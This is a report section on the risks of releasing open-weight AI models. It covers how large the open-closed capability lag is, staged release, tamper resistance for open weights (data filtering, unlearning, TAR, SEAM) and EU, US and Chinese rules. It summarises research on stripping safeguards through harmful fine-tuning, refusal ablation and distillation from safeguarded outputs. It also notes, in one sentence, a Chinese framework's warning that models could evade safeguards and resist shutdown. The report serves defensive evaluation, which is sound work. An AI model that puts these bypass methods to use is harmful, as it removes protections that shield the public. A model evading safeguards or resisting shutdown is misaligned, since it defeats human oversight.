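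Providers have usually kept their newest models out of their fine-tuning services. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared what the large developers offered. Anthropic allowed fine-tuning only of Claude 3 Haiku, an older, smaller model, through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning of its GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning for o4-mini, but did not list GPT-5. Google, the exception, allowed supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model in the comparison.

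Providers can screen the training data, test the fine-tuned model before the customer gets it, and monitor how the customer uses it. The institute says that Anthropic's and Google's services had safety mitigations but does not say what they were or how well they worked. An assessor therefore can't assume that a provider would catch a particular kind of harmful training.

Customers who can fine-tune a closed model through an API may be able to weaken its safeguards. Qi and colleagues did this in 2023 using a provider's fine-tuning service. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues showed that harmful fine-tuning could evade a provider's checks, and in 2025, Davies and colleagues argued that defenses for these services have fundamental limits. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) cites the last two papers as examples of work on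 removing a closed model's safeguards when customers have fine-tuning access.

A customer who can fine-tune a closed model may be able to do more than remove its refusals, so testing the refusal-suppressed version could underestimate the upper bound on what that customer can get. If a provider allows fine-tuning of a strong model, assessors should treat that service as a separate alternative and test a version trained within its rules. Fine-tuning access is still not equivalent to publishing the weights, because the provider can detect misuse later and delete the fine-tuned version.

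### Attackers can use both

An attacker can also use the open model and the closed service together. The closed model has more knowledge, and the open one doesn't refuse. Earlier work cited by Kaunismaa and colleagues found that people can combine models to complete harmful tasks that neither model could complete alone.

Kaunismaa and colleagues found that the combination can also produce a more dangerous open model. They fine-tuned open-weight models on harmless-seeming answers from a closed model with safeguards, and this raised the open models' ability on chemical-weapons tasks. They measured the increase as the share of the gap that it closed:

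share recovered = (F − W) / (S − W),

where W is the open model's score before this training, F is its score afterwards, and S is the score of the closed model without effective safeguards. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share was about 39%.

A language model graded the answers, and nobody tested them in a laboratory, so the figure does not measure how much more often a person would succeed. Human experts agreed with the grader's choice between two answers 88% of the time. Llama 3.3 was also an old model by 2026. But the result still shows that an assessor cannot simply compare the two kinds of access and take the worse one.

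In the 200-request example, the closed service gave a 9% chance and the open model 30%. If using both together gave 40%, the release would add 31 percentage points, but an assessor who tested each separately would count only 21.

Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers test for this kind of uplift before release and allow for future improvements in closed models. Those improvements are hard to allow for because the developer has to judge how weights it cannot change after release will perform alongside closed models that do not exist yet. Closed providers also have a responsibility, since their future releases could make existing open models more dangerous.

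### How far open models are behind

If open models are weaker than closed ones, it matters how long they stay that way. Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. For example, an open model that matches a closed model released 120 days earlier is 120 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The average lag was four months. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data, which is a fairly generous rule. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

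AISI tested two open models on cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI summarizes the lag between open and closed models as four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models it tested in 2025. On the long attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than that range implies. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier.

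Other researchers have used different tests. An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 from NIST covered nine benchmarks, including two that the developer could not have trained on. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied Epoch's cyber index to GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. The table compares their results:

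| Source | Field | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best at each date | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| NIST, May 2026 | General, including cyber | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

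Part of the variation comes from the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December, 29 days later, the unchanged model was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind on that date.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that the outside companies hosting open models for private tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. AISI's results may also overstate the lag in worst-case risk, because AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' best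 performance, and an attacker who fine-tuned them might reduce the lag.

A model that lags only slightly on a general index can lag much further in a dangerous field. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind on such an index at release. On cyber tasks, UK AISI / CAISI found that it performed significantly below the leading American models, although well ahead of GLM-5.2 on the long simulated attack. They did not estimate K3's lag in months, and they describe their results as preliminary. Their overall estimate of K3's cyber ability also has a wider margin of error than those for other models because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

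K3 scored 32.2% on the 41-task benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. By a rough calculation, the 95% margin of error on the difference could be as much as 19 points if the two results are independent, so K3's 8-point lead could be due to chance. The 44-point gap between K3 and the American models is much too large to be due to chance.

### What a lag implies for a release

The lag between closed and open models doesn't measure how dangerous the open models are. An open model six months behind was unlikely to give serious help with hacking when the best closed models couldn't either. Once closed models can, an open model with the same lag may be very dangerous. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

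AISI treats a lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. This helps only if the closed provider gives defenders access and they act on what they find. Software companies can patch many flaws in a few months, but a hospital with old equipment may need years.

A developer should also be careful about using a short average lag to justify its own release. If its model would be the most capable open one, releasing it would itself shorten the lag. The average reflects earlier developers' decisions, which a new developer doesn't have to follow.

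### Options between an API and open weights

A developer doesn't have to choose at once between keeping a model closed and publishing it. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, for example from a small group of API users to the general public, and later to open weights. Each stage should depend on what the developer learned from the previous one, and the process may stop before the weights become public. Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in one of the stages it recommends. The proposal is still sensible, because each kind of access produces evidence that tests before release cannot:

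| Access | What the assessors can learn | What they still can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored API | What people try to misuse the model for, and how often they get useful help | What attackers would do if nobody were watching |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Which kinds of training weaken refusals or improve dangerous abilities | What methods outside the service could achieve |
| Weights for vetted researchers | Whether outside specialists can make a more dangerous version than the assessors did | What thousands of users could achieve over several years |
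| Delayed release | Whether defenders have fixed known weaknesses, and how other models have changed the comparison | How the model will perform with methods invented after release |

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can check the worst-case study directly by running its dangerous-capability tests on the versions customers have trained, with their permission. If a customer's version scores 60 on a test where the assessors' best version scored 50, the assessors did not find the worst case. If hundreds of customers' versions all score lower than the assessors' best, that is some evidence that the assessors did enough, though few of those customers will have been trying to improve a dangerous ability.

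Vetted access can help defenders as well as researchers. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organizations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could prepare before the public got it. Thinking Machines also suggests letting vetted defenders fine-tune models, and notes that the winning team in a US government cybersecurity competition fine-tuned models to find and fix software flaws. Researchers need deeper access to study a model's internal activity. Giving them a copy of the weights risks theft or a leak, but the developer could reduce that risk by letting them work on its own computers.

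Delaying release helps most when defenders know what to do with the time. If they fix a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, about half will still be vulnerable after three months and a quarter after six. If they don't know what to fix, delay helps much less. In biology, a few months may make little difference, because new vaccines and better controls on laboratory supplies usually take longer. The benefit also shrinks if another developer releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

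Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence it would require before moving a model from one stage to the next. Without such rules, a staged release could merely delay a decision the developer has already made. Before the first stage, a developer could set conditions, such as requiring that no customer's fine-tuned version cross the capability threshold and that software companies patch the serious flaws the model has found. It should also set a minimum number of users and a minimum period for each stage, since a month with few customers and no reported misuse would be weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe.

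## Can a model be made to resist harmful fine-tuning, and how should such a claim be tested?

A staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but once the weights are public, only the safeguards inside the model remain. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that are hard to make dangerous. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards, or its lack of dangerous knowledge, survive fine-tuning and other changes to the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make this impractical for most attackers.

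There are three main approaches:

- Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of pre-training, so that the model never learns it.
- Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model has already acquired.
- Tamper-resistant training prepares the model for an attack, so that later harmful fine-tuning fails or ruins the model.

Filtering has held up much better than the other two so far, though mostly in small models and in biology.

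### Leaving dangerous material out of training

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted models that lacked the hazardous biology knowledge covered by the WMDP questions but were otherwise normal.

Their filter has two stages. The first flags any training document containing at least two terms from a list that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The second is a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, which judges whether a flagged document really is about dangerous biology. Fewer than 10% of documents reached the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. For both of the main filtered models, the main part of pre-training left out every document that the word list flagged, about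 8% of the total, including those the classifier would have kept.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples). They changed all the weights in two runs and trained adapters in two others. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defenses added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring back the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid the defenses added later. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

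The filtered models had one clear weakness: they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An unlearning method called circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

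O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the missing passage, a person could find it too, which limits how much the model adds. This is only partly reassuring, because a model might help someone understand and combine passages that they could find but not use on their own. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test comparing a large model that lacks knowledge of a field with one that has it when both can search.

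The models were also weak by the standards of 2025. The team stopped training once the unfiltered version answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and did not train the models to hold a conversation. The evidence therefore covers factual knowledge, measured mostly with multiple-choice questions, but not the ability to plan or troubleshoot an experiment.

The researchers also tried training a model on false biology, hoping it would be harder to correct false knowledge than to fill in missing knowledge. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the false documents still exposed them to the subject.

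### Is 10,000 steps a lot?

The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $70 at the assumed price of $2 per processor per hour. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, gives a figure of about $200. Almost any attacker could afford either amount. Nobody knows how many steps a much larger filtered model would resist. If the number stayed the same, 305 million tokens of training would cost only about $100 in computing for the trillion-parameter model in the earlier cost example, ignoring the difficulty of fitting the model into memory.

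Data may be a bigger obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good training data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. They used a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, which would probably be harder to obtain. But an attacker has to assemble the data only once, and can then use it on every filtered model or give it to others.

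Filtering can also fail. OpenAI halved some biology datasets for gpt-oss, with no clear effect. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of filtering matter. Outsiders can rarely check those details because, according to the UK AI Security Institute, developers who say they filter their data publish little about how they do it or how well it works.

Work in 2026 has mostly tried to make filtering more precise or more durable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a mostly harmless document can stay in the training data. It also reports that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. A developer could therefore restore the removed material with fairly little compute, such as for a version for trusted users, while an attacker would still need a lot of compute to do so.

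Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further. They filtered medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of the training data. Every 50 steps of pre-training, they then used some of the removed documents to push the weights in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting medical text. To measure resistance, they counted the tokens of medical papers needed to bring each model level with an unfiltered one at predicting such papers. These are the results for their largest model, with about a billion parameters:

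| Defense | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing during pre-training | 2.09 million | 20 |

Overcoming suppression took more training tokens than overcoming filtering, and the ratio grew with model size, from 3 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest. But the extra tokens would hardly hinder an attacker, because training a billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes about half a minute on one H100 and costs around two cents.

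Filtering alone failed after 0.1 million tokens here but resisted 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The models and filters were different, but the difference in measures probably explains most of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, long before it has learned enough to answer hard questions about them. Developers should therefore name the test whenever they quote a number of tokens.

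### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run, so it can't help a developer who already has a finished model. Unlearning is much cheaper. One common method, RMU, trains the model so that dangerous text produces meaningless internal activity while harmless text is processed as before. Circuit breaking also redirects the internal activity that dangerous text produces. However, either method may only block access to the knowledge and leave most of it in the weights.

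Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They attacked the results in 11 ways, five using only prompts and six changing the weights or internal activity. The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives about 25%, and on a test of conversation that shows whether the model still writes sensibly:

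| Version | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best change to the model | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% (no unlearning) | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Most of these methods would have looked successful if tested only with prompts, but fine-tuning restored most or all of the lost knowledge within 16 steps, using no more than 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by over 25 points. Only TAR largely resisted fine-tuning, but it had left the model barely able to converse.

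### Training a model to withstand an attack

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the best-known attempt at tamper-resistant training. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). At each stage of training, the developer simulates a short fine-tuning attack, measures how harmful the attacked model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimize

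average over simulated attacks A of H(A(θ)) + λ × G(θ),

where A(θ) is the model after attack A, H is how harmful it then is, G measures the damage to its ordinary abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two. The method can protect only against attacks that resemble the simulated ones.

Tamirisa and colleagues called their method, TAR, the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered. Within months, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined it in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that the outcome depended heavily on the attack's settings, so a defense could pass one test and fail a slightly different one. TAR also damaged the model's fluency and its abilities in unrelated subjects, and they cautioned against relying too much on such methods.

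More recent defenses have fared little better. The most systematic comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, using 40 trials to search for the best settings for each combination of model and attack. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a full, specific and convincing answer, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test.

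Every model, including five with added defenses, reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to change as those with 8 billion. The benchmark mostly tests whether refusals survive, so its results aren't evidence against filtering.

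Another approach, called SEAM, aims to make a model useless to anyone who trains it to be harmful. It adjusts the weights so that the change that would improve harmful answers is as close as possible to the opposite of the change that would improve ordinary answers. Training the model on harmful examples then wrecks its general abilities.

The attacker can get around this by not training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried refusal ablation, the weight edit described earlier, on models protected by TAR and SEAM. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the share of successful attacks from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. The figure for an undefended model was 85%.

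Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted the best, which overstates what a single edit would achieve. Ten well-chosen versions still gave about 85% of the full effect on average. The results for TAR are less certain, because the paper gives two figures, 33% and 77%, for what should be the same measurement on another set of requests. Adding refusal ablation to the defense's own training lowered the success rates by 10% to 20%, but many attacks still worked.

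### How to test a claim of tamper resistance

Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report that their defenses withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that outside testers have broken every such defense added after pre-training within several hundred steps. The outside testers had more reason than the developers to look for an attack that worked.

**Assessors should test several kinds of attack.** In *TamperBench*, the attack that was most harmful overall was the worst for only 14 of the 21 models, so an assessor who used only that attack would have underestimated the risk from the other seven. The tests should include full fine-tuning, adapters, harmless fine-tuning and methods that need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, also argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. For models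 whose training data was filtered, assessors should also put the removed information in the prompt, before and after fine-tuning.

A test of a defense should search for the most effective attack settings. Hossain and colleagues tested a defense called Booster against a weak attack that used 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. Once they had tuned the defense, it cut the harmfulness score of one attacked model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82. A developer who published only the weak test could claim success for a defense that would not stop a serious attacker.

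**Repeat every attack.** Fine-tuning involves chance, for example in the order of the examples. If an attack fails in all of n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an attack fails in all three test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Even after 30 failures in 30 runs, the limit is almost 10%. An attacker who succeeds in 10% of runs can discard the failures, and needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success, which would cost $2,200 at $100 a run.

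Assessors should know how the defense works, have the training code if possible, and be free to design an attack specifically against it. A defense that depends on secrecy is poorly suited to released weights, which anyone can study for years.

Assessors should test a model's general ability as well as its refusals, and should do so before the defense, after it and after the attack. When *TamperBench* dropped the requirement to preserve general ability, one Qwen model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Its answers to harmful requests looked dangerous to the grader, but a model that damaged might be of little use to anyone. The opposite mistake is to credit a defense with removing knowledge when it has made the model worse at everything.

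Evaluators also need to rule out shortcuts that let a model answer test questions correctly without knowing the subject. On the standard WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested the models without showing them the options together.

The number of fine-tuning steps in an attack means little unless the report also gives the batch size, the amount of distinct data, the compute used and the time people spent. It is also better to test the model throughout the attack, as *TamperTest* (another 2026 benchmark) does, than only at the end. Two defenses may both fail completely after 10,000 steps, but if one lost most of its effect in the first 50, it was much weaker.

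Testing a claim about filtering also requires an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that the study that fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes had no such model, so nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter. The paper trains protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering and measures how much computing it takes to recover the lost capability. A second full training run may be too expensive for a very large model, but a developer can train smaller pairs and check whether the computing needed for recovery rises with model size.

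### What is a tenfold increase in cost worth?

Suppose a developer shows convincingly that its defense makes harmful fine-tuning ten times as expensive. This could mean very different things, depending on which cost has risen. In this invented example, an attacker needs $20,000 of expert data and $100 of computing:

| Effect of the defense | Data | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $100 | $20,100 |
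| Ten times as many steps on the same data | $20,000 | $1,000 | $21,000 |
| Ten times as much data | $200,000 | $1,000 | $201,000 |

Requiring ten times as many fine-tuning steps raises the total cost of an attack by only 4%, while requiring ten times as much data puts the attack out of reach of most individuals. A model's resistance should be judged by the cheapest attack that succeeds. If fine-tuning becomes ten times as expensive but refusal ablation works as well as before, an attacker who only wants to remove refusals can use ablation at no extra cost.

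The effect of a tenfold increase in the cost of an attack also depends on the starting cost. A rise from $200 to $2,000 would deter few skilled people, while a rise from $20,000 to $200,000 would leave mainly funded groups able to pay for the attack. Even then, one of those groups might publish its modified model. Suppose 100 groups could afford the attack without the defense and 10 could afford it with the defense, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of carrying it out and publishing the result. The defense would lower the chance that at least one group does so within a year from 87% to 18%, but the chance over five years would still be 64%.

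On these numbers, the defense mainly delays attackers, and the delay shrinks if attacks get cheaper. If the cost of an attack halves every year, a tenfold increase in that cost is erased in a little over three years. As with a delayed release, the extra time helps only if defenders use it.

For a release decision, the simplest approach is to run the worst-case study on the defended model at several budgets and use those scores. If the defended model crosses the capability threshold after $100,000 of work instead of $10,000, the developer can judge the risk from the higher figure. It shouldn't lower its risk estimate further because the model is "tamper-resistant", since the scores already include the effect of the defense. If the model crosses the threshold at a budget the developer had decided to guard against, the defense is insufficient, however much it raised the budget needed.

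### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of such facts. A developer can remove papers on enhancing viruses and still have a model that knows a great deal of biology, although the filtering also removes some useful research.

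In computer security, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Someone who repairs a flaw has to understand how it could be exploited, and both jobs require programming skill. Casper and colleagues therefore treat it as an open question whether filtering training data can limit a model's hacking ability without harming defensive work. Removing all the relevant text could also make the model worse at writing software, which is one of the main things people want it for.

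Two other differences make hacking ability easier to restore in a filtered model. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that many hacking failures come from poor use of tools and time, which training on any kind of long computer task could correct. An attacker also needs less expert-written data, because a computer can check whether an attempted break-in worked and reinforcement learning can use the result. The expense that may protect a filtered biology model is therefore likely to be smaller for hacking. The weakness to supplied information also matters more, since a hacking agent can read manuals and published reports of flaws while it works.

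*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes training a model to give hazardous answers when a special marker is present and to refuse when it isn't. Without the marker, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answered only about 18% of hazardous questions correctly and kept 93% of their general performance. The method also worked in a test on cybersecurity. But the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, so someone who downloads the model could look for the marker or train the refusals away. The method therefore seems better suited to closed models.

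A developer that publishes a version of its model with reduced hacking ability usually has the full version too, so it can easily test how much of that ability fine-tuning restores. If the full version scores 60 on a set of exploit tasks, the reduced one scores 25, and $1,000 of fine-tuning raises the reduced one to 50, the attack has restored 25 of the 35 missing points, or 71%. The developer should publish all three scores, because the reduced version's score before fine-tuning is weak evidence of how long the reduction will last. It should also try several budgets and include ordinary training on programming, since many customers will do that anyway.

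## What do laws, standards and company policies require, and what do developers report?

Most developers don't publish scores like these, and few rules require them to. The European Union comes closest to requiring worst-case fine-tuning, but its binding law requires adversarial testing only in general terms. Only a voluntary code mentions fine-tuning by name. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments, but doesn't specify any tests. Otherwise, developers mostly decide what to test through their own policies, which they can change.

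### What the EU asks of a model's provider

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching them since August 2026. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest this, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

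The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties still apply if they publish the weights. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation requirements, but not for models that pose systemic risk. Offering weights for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market there, so the duties also apply to American and Chinese developers who do so.

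The Act does not specify what "adversarial testing" must involve, so a provider could read it as a week of trick prompts or as months of reinforcement learning. Most of the detail is in the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

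Several commitments in the Code bear directly on modified models:

- Signatories must bring out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods that minimize the risk of underestimating it. The Code lists fine-tuning as one such method.
- Their elicitation must at least match what realistic attackers could do.
- Their safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they release the model.
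- They must give evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a refusal-suppressed version, if one exists.

For an open-weight release, these commitments come close to requiring developers to test worst-case fine-tuning. Realistic attackers can fine-tune published weights, so an assessment without fine-tuning doesn't match what they can do. The requirement for robust safeguards is also hard to meet, because safety training alone doesn't withstand fine-tuning.

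A reluctant developer could still do little or no fine-tuning under this wording, because the Code lists fine-tuning only as an example of what elicitation "may include" and sets no minimum budget for it. A developer that has never made a version of its model with refusals suppressed also has none to give its evaluators.

That room may shrink over time. METR's (2025) template for company safety frameworks, which is based on the Code and on California's law, quotes the Code's definition of state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Since OpenAI has published a worst-case fine-tuning study and several expert bodies recommend the method, a signatory can hardly claim that testing only the released version meets that definition.

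Signatories report their results to the Commission's AI Office, but they must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore know much more about a model than the people who download it.

### When does someone who modifies a model become responsible for it?

As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

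Inkling shows how high this line is. Thinking Machines trained the model, which has 41 billion active parameters, on 45 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier for training costs, that took about

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is too close to the 10²⁵ presumption threshold to tell from the rough formula whether Inkling is above or below it. A third of the total is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to training the model on another 15 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning run in the earlier cost example, which used a billion tokens on a model with the same number of active parameters, took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1/15,000 of the one-third threshold.

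At the assumed prices, the run cost about $340 in computing, while reaching the threshold would cost about $5 million. An attacker who spent $1 million on computing would reach only a fifth of the threshold. Refusal ablation would use a tiny fraction of the computing needed to reach it.

As intended, the rule avoids making every business that adapts a model to its own documents a regulated provider. But it also means that hardly anyone who makes a dangerous version will have a legal duty to assess it, and a malicious person might ignore such a duty anyway.

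Testing modified versions after release is a poor substitute for testing the original model beforehand. Casper and colleagues point out that hosting platforms already struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. Testing how thousands of models respond to further tampering would be especially expensive, because evaluators would have to pay to fine-tune each one. The original developer has only one model to test and can test it before anyone else has the weights.

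The amount of computing used in training is also only a rough guide to which original models need this kind of study. At the processor speed assumed earlier, the 2.1 million processor-hours OpenAI spent training gpt-oss-120b correspond to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. If that estimate is right, the most detailed published study of worst-case fine-tuning concerns a model that the EU would not presume to be risky.

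### The United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep monitoring for risks. NTIA also recommended that the government standardize testing and auditing methods and require audits where appropriate and lawful. It observed that the abilities of closed models are a good indicator of what open models may be able to do later. If so, a government could start designing its tests before a dangerous open model exists. President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the report in January 2025.

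NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1. In the second draft, from January 2025, NIST recommends that developers measure the risk of misuse before they deploy a model. It also recognizes that sharing the weights limits developers' options for monitoring misuse and responding to it.

More recently, the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for new models. Little is known about it, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The exclusion would cover models from American developers such as Meta and Reflection AI, as well as the Chinese models that many US companies use. MacCarthy argues that the review should include open-weight models.

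He has a strong case, because a review before release matters most when the developer can't correct the model afterwards. But Chinese developers might not take part in a voluntary American review. The US government can test their models once the weights are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then it can only warn people about what it finds.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must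 also publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

The law clearly covers published weights, since it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. But it doesn't require the developer to test a modified version. A company could comply by describing an assessment of the released version alone, though readers could at least see that this was all it had described.

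Under California law, someone who lightly fine-tunes a covered model does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing that person has used for training. Training Inkling took about a ninth of the computing needed for the law to apply. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, broadly follows California's approach.

### China's guidance

Until recently, Chinese rules mostly applied to public online services inside the country. Companies that published weights on international platforms treated the weights as research tools and a way to catch up with American competitors, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

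In September 2026 TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. This version is the first to warn that the most capable models could get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. The framework is guidance, and developers can't learn from this warning alone how to test weights that other people can retrain.

Some Chinese companies have already changed what they release. Alibaba and Tencent published advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities, the same article reports.

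### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risks. The company says it will keep publishing weights, but approving a model for its online service no longer implies approving its weights for download. Two informative accounts by Chinese journalists are *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) and *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026).

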